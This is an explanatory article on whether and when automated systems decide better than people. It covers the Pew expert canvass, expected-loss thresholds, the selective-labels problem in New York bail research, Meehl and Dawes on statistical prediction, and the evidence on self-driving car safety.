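# Optimists and Pessimists on When Machines Will Decide Better Than People

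## What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Automated decision-making is the use of fixed rules, statistical formulas or artificial intelligence (AI) to make a choice for a person or to steer the choice a person makes. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, and courts in the United States use them to score defendants before bail hearings. Welfare agencies use them to screen claims, and armed forces use them to pick out targets. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over whether and when these systems will make consequential decisions better than people do, meaning decisions that materially affect someone's health, liberty, income or safety, or the fate of many people.

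Most accounts of the debate divide its participants into optimists and pessimists. These labels cause a fair amount of confusion, because one person may be optimistic about what machines will be able to do, and another about what will happen to people once machines can do it.

### Three questions

Whether machines will decide better than people is a question about performance. A forecast of when they will do so predicts a threshold, the point at which a system decides a given kind of case better than the people who now decide it. Whether people should then hand over the decision is a different question because it depends on what they want from the decision and whom they want to hold accountable for it. Handover means giving a system the effective power to decide, whether or not a person still signs off.

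*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) collected forecasts from several hundred people. One of them, Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, saw little to worry about. He wrote that when autonomous systems make important decisions, those decisions will on average be more accurate and timely than human ones, "or else they wouldn't be used". Atkinson is inferring that a system is good from the fact that somebody bought it. This is reasonable when the buyer suffers from the system's errors, as a farmer does from a bad yield forecast. It is much weaker when a benefits office buys a screening tool and the claimants suffer from the errors. Christopher Savage, a legal and regulatory specialist in the same collection, expected most systems to come from organisations with an interest in "steering people's decisions in particular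 ways".

Others favour handing decisions to machines without first showing that machines decide well. Marcus Foth, a professor of informatics in Australia, wrote in Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life* that, given the state of humanity and the planet, it would be "absolutely a good thing" if the people now in control had lost it by 2035. His case rests on the poor record of the people in charge, which does not by itself show that any particular machine would decide better.

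### Predictions and decisions

A prediction estimates something nobody yet knows, such as how likely a patient is to die within a month, while a decision picks an action, such as operating or sending the patient home. Using a prediction to make a decision also requires a goal, such as a longer life or less pain in a shorter one, and a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be.

The weighing comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose that treating someone who did not need it does harm F, that failing to treat someone who did need it does harm M, and that a correct choice does no harm. If the probability that the patient needs treatment is p, then treating carries an expected harm of (1 − p)F and holding back carries pM. Treating is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which works out as

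p > F / (F + M).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Two doctors may therefore agree that a patient has a 30% risk but disagree about whether to treat. A better model estimates the risk more accurately, but someone still has to decide how bad each error is. That may be a legislature, a hospital board or the patient, and quite often it is an engineer who left a default setting in place.

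Bail has the same structure, because even a perfect forecast of who will reoffend would leave open how much liberty the state may take from someone to prevent a given amount of crime. Yet many institutions treat the forecast as the decision. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this practice "predictive optimization", meaning the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. They and their co-authors had earlier counted about 50 applications, including risk scores for crime and child maltreatment.

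Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University whose forecast Anderson and Rainie also printed, divided decisions between people and machines in much the same way. He expected AI to take over routine, repeated judgements, such as whether a radiology image shows a tumour, and to make them more consistent. He expected people to keep the choices where outcomes are very uncertain or where they disagree about objectives. His examples were going to war and voting, but also buying a dishwasher and picking a television programme. The television example already looks doubtful, given how much viewing starts from an automated recommendation, and it suggests that people are more willing to hand over decisions than his distinction would predict.

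### A threshold for each kind of decision

Machines won't become better than people at every kind of decision at the same time, because what makes a decision hard for a machine varies from one kind to another. A chess program gets feedback on its moves within hours, but a parole board may wait years for feedback on its decisions, and it never learns what the prisoners it kept inside would have done. The timing also depends on which people the machine is compared with, since a system may beat a tired generalist long before it beats a team of specialists.

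Raymond Perrault, who directed the AI centre at the research institute SRI International for three decades, distinguished between kinds of decisions in his essay for Pew Research Center. He could imagine people delegating simple investments, but never the choice of which house to buy. In health care, he expected growing support from AI but no full automation of life-and-death choices. He thought automating tax collection would save money and improve fairness, but he expected politics to block it. As a general rule, he held that people need more control as machine errors become more likely or their consequences get worse. This rule mixes the questions of performance and handover, but it is useful because a system might decide better than people on average and still make rare errors that leave nobody willing to hand it the decision.

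Ray Schroeder, a specialist in online education, pointed out to Anderson and Rainie that a self-driving car may have a hundredth of a second to avoid a collision. The designers can install a human override, but no human can use it in time, so people hand over that decision when they choose to let the car drive.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means a system that matches people at every task. Taken literally, a forecast of AGI therefore gives a date for the last threshold. Machines would cross most of the others earlier, some by decades.

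### Four positions

Optimists and pessimists disagree about how soon machines will reach the capability thresholds that matter and whether relying on machines will leave people better off. People can be optimistic or pessimistic about each question separately, and all four combinations have serious defenders.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, welcomes machines that decide better than people and expects them soon. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) predicted "medical superintelligence in the next few years", with expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis. The Star's *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025) reported a more exact forecast of two to three years, and his admission that the work still needed breakthroughs. His main evidence was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that runs a language model as a virtual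 panel of doctors. King and Nori tested it in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system could question the simulated patient and order tests before naming a disease. It was right in 85.5% of cases, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20%.

Suleyman wrote that human doctors "max out" at about 20%, but that figure was an average for doctors working without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. In a later version of the study, which Microsoft published in October 2026, physicians with reference materials reached 36%, still far below the system's 83%. But the study measured diagnosis, which is closer to a prediction than to a decision about treatment, and King and Nori themselves described AI as a complement to doctors. Suleyman's support for such systems is also conditional. He conceded that nobody he had met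 had "a reassuring answer" to the problem of containing systems that keep getting smarter, and he proposed to keep Microsoft's within particular domains.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expects the machines at least as soon and dreads them. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said AGI "could be a year or two" away. He said that if a system knows people better than they know themselves and they let it choose for them, they may like the results but are no longer in control. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that giving the system orders instead does not solve the problem, because orders conflict, human language is ambiguous, and a machine can follow an instruction literally with disastrous results. He considers partial safety equivalent to no safety when extinction is a possible outcome.

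The paper covers the worst case by design, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier systems to later work. It therefore implies little about a formula that scores bail applicants. It also makes little sense to average Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of catastrophe with the 10% to 20% given by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed the two figures together, and Hinton called all such numbers wild guesses. The notes to a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, describe Yampolskiy's figure as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast". He uses it to express his view that permanent control of a smarter system is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is.

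Yampolskiy and Suleyman are closer on medicine than their reputations suggest. Yampolskiy would happily build superhuman tools that each cure one specific disease, provided a human decides to deploy them. Suleyman wants superintelligence confined to specific domains. They disagree mainly about whether anyone should go on to build general superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the third position, that change will be slow and manageable. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations stay in control throughout. They think keeping that control does not require drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

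The fourth position is that the machines are overrated and already doing harm. Its best-known supporters are critics of algorithms in welfare and policing, such as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose *Automating Inequality* (2018) examined automated systems that American agencies use on poor families. Andre Brock, a media scholar at Georgia Tech, told Pew Research Center that automated decisions in 2035 would resemble "robo-signing" foreclosure courts, a reference to lenders approving repossession papers in bulk without reading them. Critics also question grander promises about AI. According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the professional tasks Suleyman expects AI to master are mostly prosaic computer work such as filling in spreadsheets.

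There are two complaints here, and they call for different remedies. The first is that the systems predict badly. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this complaint, citing a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Better engineering could fix that. The second complaint, Brock's, is about whose interests the system serves, or in the terms used above, who sets F and M. A more accurate model would not resolve this complaint, and could make matters worse if the aim is exploitative.

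### What 540 experts expected

The canvass by Pew and Elon University is probably the most quoted attempt to count how many people take each side in this dispute. Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, Anderson and Rainie asked whether, by 2035, AI-powered machines and systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of those who answered this yes-or-no question, 56% chose no and 44% chose yes.

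Those who said no most often argued that the companies and governments behind the dominant systems have little incentive to give individuals control. They also expected people to keep trading control for convenience, as they mostly have when offered the choice, and thought the technology too complex and opaque for ordinary users to direct. Many who said yes argued that people have long adapted their tools, through regulation and new social norms, until most benefit, and expected them to do so again. Some expected customers to demand control and firms to supply it. Others who said yes expected people to have more agency in some settings and less in others.

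The percentages are weak evidence. More than 10,000 invitations produced 540 respondents, who selected themselves and could pass the link to others. Pew stated that the canvass was not scientific and that its results describe only the people who replied. The account of the method also describes the 44% as those who "hope or expect" that people will be in control, so the figure may include people who hope for this without expecting it. All the answers predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

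The question's wording also limits what the result shows. Pew asked how designers will build systems, and none of the leading reasons on either side depends on whether machines decide well. A respondent could answer no expecting machines so good that nobody bothers to overrule them, or bad machines that people are stuck with. Foth regarded the loss of control as progress. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science at the University of North Carolina, complained that Pew had left out the more interesting question: "Is this a good thing for humans?"

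### From 1954 to 2026

The dispute took its modern form in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to make some decisions even if they can. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, after which regulators added circuit breakers to halt runaway markets. Yampolskiy published his case against controllability in 2020, and Pew released its canvass in February 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the first MAI-DxO results and Suleyman's forecast all appeared in 2025. In September 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In October the journal *Science* published the newer MAI-DxO study, and Park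 Jeong-min (2026) reported in *Better Than a Doctor*, for the Korean outlet iNews24, that the next step was a trial of the system with real patients at a Boston hospital.

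## How to tell whether a machine decides better than a person

To compare a machine with a person, someone has to choose the cases, the comparator (the people whose performance the machine has to beat), the outcome that counts as success, and how much weight to give each kind of error. The arithmetic after that is easy, and most of the disagreement comes from the four choices. A headline such as "AI beats doctors" usually leaves out all of them.

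### Expected loss

The expected loss from a machine's or a person's decisions is the number of misses times the harm from each miss, plus the number of false alarms times the harm from each false alarm. The machine decides better if its expected loss is lower than the person's.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 are seriously ill. Doctors miss 10 of the ill patients and raise 100 false alarms among the healthy ones. A machine that examines the same patients misses 15 and raises 20 false alarms. The doctors make 110 errors and the machine 35, so the doctors are correct for 89% of the patients and the machine for 96.5%.

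Accuracy counts every error as equally bad, though, and that can give silly results. A rule that sends everybody home would miss all 50 ill patients and still score 95%, comfortably ahead of the doctors. With M for the harm of a miss and F for the harm of a false alarm, as before, the doctors' loss is 10M + 100F and the machine's is 15M + 20F. The machine is worse when

15M + 20F > 10M + 100F, which simplifies to M > 16F.

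So the more accurate machine makes worse decisions whenever a miss does more than 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. The losses below count the harm from one false alarm as 1.

| | Doctors | Machine | Send everybody home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 50 ill) | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| False alarms (of 950 healthy) | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 96.5% | 95% |
| Loss if a miss costs 10 | 200 | 170 | 500 |
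| Loss if a miss costs 16 | 260 | 260 | 800 |
| Loss if a miss costs 30 | 400 | 470 | 1,500 |

A hospital manager who thinks of false alarms as needless biopsies might put a miss at 10 and conclude that the machine has passed the threshold, while a woman whose father died of a cancer his doctors overlooked might put it at 30 and conclude that it hasn't. They agree about every number in the upper half of the table, so more data of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

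In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use "judgment" to mean deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and they leave open who should do it. When a scan shows a liver mass with a one-in-three chance of being malignant, someone has to weigh a biopsy against doing nothing. That may be the radiologist or someone who handles the case later.

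Sometimes we can compare the machine with the doctors without agreeing on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Most of these machines produce a probability, and the hospital chooses how high it must be to set off an alarm. Suppose the hospital lowers this cut-off until the machine misses only 10 patients, as the doctors do. If the machine now raises 60 false alarms, it is better than the doctors however the two errors are weighed, because it misses the same number of patients and raises fewer false alarms. If it raises 150, the doctors are better by the same reasoning. Readers can't make this comparison when a trial reports the machine's errors at only one cut-off, which is a reason to be suspicious of such a trial.

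The machine missed 30% of the ill patients and the doctors 20%, but with only 50 ill patients, that gap could easily be due to chance. If the two groups of results came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −7 to +27 percentage points. Researchers often report such a result as parity, meaning only that the data do not show a clear difference between the machine and the doctors. This does not show that the two are equally good, because the result is also consistent with the machine missing far more patients. The gap in false alarms is far too wide to be due to chance. Because serious illness is rarer than health, trials often measure the rate of false alarms more precisely than the rate of missed illness, which is the more harmful error.

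### Which cases, which people, which outcome

Whether the machine or the person decides better can depend on which cases are chosen, even if neither's skill changes. In the example, the doctors catch 80% of ill patients and the machine 70%, but the doctors raise false alarms for 10.5% of healthy patients and the machine for 2.1%. If these rates hold everywhere, the machine is the better choice for a screening programme where 5 people in 1,000 are ill, unless a miss is more than about 168 times as bad as a false alarm. In an emergency department where 200 in 1,000 are ill, that threshold falls to 3.4 times, and almost anyone would keep the doctors.

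The natural comparator is whoever would make the decision if the machine did not, with whatever help they normally have. In Microsoft's 2025 diagnosis study, the physicians had to work without reference materials. The physicians in the later version, published in October 2026, had them and scored higher. But people can reasonably want different comparators. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock compared self-driving cars with everyone on American roads, including motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users in general. Leaving motorcyclists out would lower the human death rate, making it harder for the cars to beat. Kalra and Paddock kept them in, partly because some might switch to self-driving cars.

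Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, according to figures Kalra and Paddock cite, so a self-driving car could drive better than the average person but worse than a sober one. A transport ministry should care about the average, since drunk drivers are among the people the machine would replace. A careful driver deciding whether to buy the car has good reason to compare it with a sober driver instead.

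It is just as easy to measure the wrong outcome. Courts want to prevent crime, but their records show arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. A model can get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting crime.

### When the outcome is missing

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that defendant would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", exists only for cases that a human decided one way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes doctors who predict whether a comatose patient will recover when they decide whether to continue life support, a prediction nobody can check if they stop it.

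A model trained on court records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y for people with recorded characteristics X whom a judge released (D = 1). A court using the model needs P(Y | X), the chance for everyone with those characteristics. The two are equal only if judges are as likely to release risky people as safe ones with the same recorded characteristics. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge often sets bail and release then depends on whether the defendant can pay it, so the people with known outcomes are partly selected by their ability to pay.

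Past decisions can also distort the outcomes that researchers do see. One hospital model rated asthma patients as low risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment kept them well.

The best-known attempt to get around selective labels is a study of bail in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a model that predicted whether defendants would miss a court date, the only risk New York law required judges to consider. The study used 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide on release. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The study refers to missed court dates as "crime", so its headline reductions in crime are reductions in missed court dates. The working paper (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017)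 explains the method at length.

The judges' decisions departed most from the model's predictions for the riskiest defendants. The model predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the top 1%, but judges released nearly half of them, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. That doesn't prove that the judges misjudged anyone, because they may have disliked jailing people before trial and reserved jail for defendants who seemed even riskier.

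Kleinberg and colleagues tested how well judges rank defendants by risk by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, see much the same mix of people. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges were good at ranking defendants by risk, the extra people the stricter group jailed would have been the riskiest of those the lenient group released. The stricter group could have made all its extra jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them came from that group.

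The researchers then used the model to choose whom else to jail, removing defendants from the group the lenient judges had released, in order of predicted risk, until as many people were in jail as under the stricter judges. The stricter judges had cut crime by 9.9% by jailing 6.6 percentage points more people. Using the model would have cut it by 20.1% with the same amount of jailing, or by 9.9% with an increase of only 2.8 points. Because the design only moves people from release into jail, the outcome of everyone it moves is already known and doesn't have to be guessed.

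The technique assumes that lenient judges were no better than stricter ones at spotting danger that was not recorded in the files. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants released by lenient judges. The model predicted about equally well how defendants released by stricter judges would behave. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls an early form of the technique, known as contraction, "heuristic", and works out formally what can be learned about the missing outcomes from differences between decision-makers.

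The famous figures come from a bolder simulation in which the model decides every case and therefore releases some people whom judges jailed. In the published version, it cuts crime by up to 24.7% with no more jailing, or cuts jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The researchers had to guess how the newly released defendants would behave, and assumed they would act like released defendants with similar records. That assumption can fail when judges see something the files omit. In the researchers' example, judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, but the files don't mention tattoos, so the model will predict that all young defendants are as safe as those without one.

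So they also tried the harshest assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The reduction in crime fell to roughly 14% (58.3% of the original estimate), and the reduction in jailing fell to roughly 18.5% (44.2% of the original). Even these estimates favour the model. A similar simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties showed reductions of either 18.8% in crime or 24.5% in jailing.

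Researchers can often give only a range for how a model compares with judges. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this happens when judges know things that are not in the data. Getting a single number requires assuming that, among people with the same file, the decision to release carries no further information about risk, and that every type of defendant has some chance of release. All the New York simulations also assume that judges would always follow the model, although Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that people frequently override such recommendations.

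### When the judge wants something else

A model that predicts missed court dates better than judges do may be better at only part of their job. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. They chose to study bail because the law makes that decision depend almost entirely on a prediction. They thought it would be "foolish" to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter.

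Even in bail, judges may have considered more than the law required. They might have cared most about violence. With the release rate held constant, the model that predicted missed court dates would also have cut arrests for violent crime by 15%, and a version that predicted murder, rape and robbery would have cut arrests for those crimes by 57.3%. Judges might also have cared about racial equality. Minority defendants would make up 90.1% of the jail population under the model, compared with 88.9% under the judges, but making the model match the judges' racial mix would barely reduce the gain.

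The judges' own record on race was poor. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions, after allowing for differences in risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that judges who were given a risk score still took account of the defendant's age, gender and race. So judges may add compassion or local knowledge to a prediction, but they also add racial discrimination.

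The New York data contained nothing about jobs or families. If a judge releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for three children, that is not a mistake, but the comparison counts it as one. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reanalysed the same records to address this problem in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. Ludwig had worked on the original study. They used a test from Rambachan (2024), *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, which checks whether any combination of preferences and private information could justify a judge's choices if the judge had read the risk correctly. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

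The test must limit what judges may care about, because otherwise some preference could justify any decision. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several limits, allowing judges to treat defendants differently by race, by race and age, or by race and the seriousness of the charge. Depending on the limit, between 20% and 32% of the 25 busiest judges failed. Those who failed reacted too little to differences in risk, and their clearest mistakes were about the safest and riskiest defendants.

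In the original study, the model beat every one of the 25 busiest judges. When researchers reanalyzed the same data and allowed for a wider range of aims the judges might have had, they could demonstrate mistakes by only a minority of them. The remaining judges may still be inaccurate, since the test establishes only that some set of aims would justify their decisions.

A statistical rule did not always improve on the judges who failed, either. It did better at most of the weights that Rambachan and Ludwig tried for the harm of jailing someone who would have turned up for court. Between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, however, it made no difference or did worse. The doctors' table shows a similar pattern.

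Judges' private information may also not improve their decisions much. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a handful of cues can reproduce bail decisions accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that copied the judges, using no data on what defendants did afterwards, and it outperformed them. The model followed the judges' usual policy without their case-by-case departures from it, so whatever prompted those departures, perhaps a defendant's manner in court or the judge's mood, did more harm than good on average. A few departures may still have been well worth making. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* suggests that judges follow a rule in most cases and use discretion where extra information matters, which would leave room for such departures.

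### When the failures are rare

Bail decisions produce hundreds of thousands of outcomes, but where errors are rare and disastrous, a record without errors may be very weak evidence of good decisions.

Suppose a system fails with probability f each time it is used. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a run of n uses without a failure rules out that value of f with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f). The numerator is about −3 and, for small f, the denominator is about −f, so n ≈ 3/f. Therefore, n uses without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If a machine has run a hospital ward for 1,000 nights without a disaster, its true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 nights, or about one disaster a year.

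Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over the same distance, and would have about a one in twenty chance of causing none.

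A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for showing a 20% improvement on human drivers as 5 billion miles, and criticises such estimates for using a bell curve when there are too few crashes for one to be appropriate.

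Critics have also argued that the RAND figures are too high. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that researchers should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is correct but changes the result only slightly. The site also points out that 67 million miles would be enough at a confidence level of 50%. However, a car no safer than a human driver would pass that test half the time, which seems a low standard for a licence.

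A better objection is that road miles are not the only evidence of a car's safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a safety researcher argued that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road and have grounds for confidence before the first mile. The driving then adds to that confidence. On this view, only someone who knew nothing about the car except its mileage would need 275 million miles. The difficulty is then in judging the earlier evidence, which usually comes from the company.

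Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now covered nearly that distance, 271 million miles, without a driver. RAND's 275 million is for miles without a death, while Waymo's announcement concerned crashes with injuries, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But 271 million miles is ample for judging injuries. The company reported 841 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That means about 185 crashes where people would have had about 1,025, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

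The human benchmark used for comparison could explain part of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. That is a fair complaint about the exact percentage, but only a very large error in the data would erase a threefold difference.

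It is harder to say whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. Waymo's advantage appears to be larger for severe crashes, with 95% fewer according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well, assuming a serious crash is about as likely to kill when a machine is driving as when a person is. A machine with some rare blind spot of its own could make that assumption false without any sign of it in the injury figures.

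### When the cases change

All of this evidence comes from past cases, so it may not show how well a machine will decide after people hand over to it. The cases a system handles later can differ from those on which people built or tested it, a change called distribution shift. A machine that passed the threshold can then fall short of it, even if the original test had no fault.

A machine that decides well in one place may do worse in another. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The same score therefore indicates a much lower risk there, and courts that keep the same cut-off lock up too many people. Waymo's record may contain a smaller example. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans,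 Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception to the company's generally lower crash rate.

A model's advantage over judges may also change over time. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a version of their model on cases up to 2012 and tested it on the first five months of 2013, and its advantage was, if anything, larger. This suggests that the advantage can last for at least a few months. In 2019, however, New York changed the rules on when judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their findings hold under the new rules.

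The machine may also change. Engineers keep updating the software in self-driving cars, and an old version's miles are good evidence about a new one only if the update changed nothing important. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* treats the assumption that everything stays the same as a best case. A company's claim is certainly too strong if the record is too short to support it even on that assumption.

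People also change, sometimes in response to the machine. Tax cheats learn which deductions get flagged. Doctors get better tools, so a machine that beat them three years ago may not beat them now. After a full handover, this is difficult to check because people no longer make decisions that can be compared with the machine's. An institution that wants to know whether its machine still decides better has to keep sending some randomly chosen cases to people.

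## Where machines have outperformed experts and where they have not

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas on the same cases decades before any software was good enough to trust with a decision. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. They tested predictions such as who would do well at college, who would break parole and which psychiatric patients would recover. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

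The formulas were simple. In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin predicted the grades of Minnesota freshmen from two numbers, their high school rank and their aptitude test score. The university's counsellors had both numbers, plus further test results and an interview with each student, but their predictions were no better than the formula's, and for men they were somewhat worse.

In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians clearly won in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

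In about half of these studies, neither formulas nor experts clearly won, so people overstate the results when they cite them, as they often do, as proof that formulas beat experts. Even a tie favors the formula, though, because a formula costs almost nothing to run. Diagnosis is a partial exception. Rules for estimating whether a patient has a particular disease rarely outperform doctors' own judgment in studies comparing the two. Usually one misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms, so the choice depends on how bad each error is.

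### Why simple formulas do well

Unlike people, a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. Suppose a parole officer rates a stack of files twice, weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If the variation is random, the correlation between the officer's ratings and what the prisoners later do will be only 0.8 (√0.64) times what it would be if the officer applied the same opinions consistently. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' own judgments about psychiatric patients, and most of the formulas did better than the clinician they copied. The model that imitated New York's bail judges and outperformed them is a later example of the same effect.

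Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Statisticians normally use past cases to work out how much weight each predictor deserves. Dawes skipped that step. He put every predictor on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, reversed the sign of any that counted against the outcome, and added them up:

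score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

Dawes tested an equal-weight formula on graduate students at Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students. The equal-weight formula had a correlation of 0.48, and a formula with fitted weights had 0.38 on students whose records were not used to fit it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because only admitted students received faculty ratings, and the committee had already rejected the applicants it thought weakest. This is the selective labels problem again, but it does not explain why equal weights beat fitted ones.

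That result comes from the arithmetic of weighted sums. Suppose two predictors on the same scale correlate at 0.5, and the ideal formula weights the first twice as heavily as the second. The ideal scores have a variance of 4 + 1 + 2(2)(0.5) = 7, the equal-weight scores have a variance of 1 + 1 + 2(0.5) = 3, and their covariance is 2 + 1 + 3(0.5) = 4.5. The two sets of scores therefore correlate at 4.5 / √(7 × 3), or 0.98, and rank people almost identically. Fitted weights always contain some error, and with a few hundred past cases or fewer, that error can easily reduce accuracy more than using equal weights does. Equal weights work less well when the predictors are negatively correlated. If the correlation in the example were −0.5, the two sets of scores would correlate at only 0.87.

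Dawes still saw a need for experts. He thought they were good at knowing which factors matter, such as grades and test scores, and in which direction, but bad at combining them in their heads.

Meehl himself described when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with 90% probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the forecast, because no formula will account for the broken leg. Such accidents are too rare to show up in the data.

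A hunch can feel as decisive as news of a broken leg. The odds were 9 to 1 that the professor would go out, so news justifies betting against it only if it is more than nine times as likely to be true of a man who stays at home as of a man who goes out. A broken leg easily meets that test, but "he looked tired on Thursday" does not. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

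The broken-leg exception has narrowed since Meehl described it. His formulas could use only facts that somebody had chosen and coded in advance. A language model can read free text, so it can account for a broken leg if someone wrote it down. People still have an advantage with information that nobody records, such as how a patient walks into the room.

### Diagnosis on paper

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO works from free text of this kind. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) noted that most medical AI models take in all of a patient's symptoms, test results and scans at once. MAI-DxO has to gather this information step by step.

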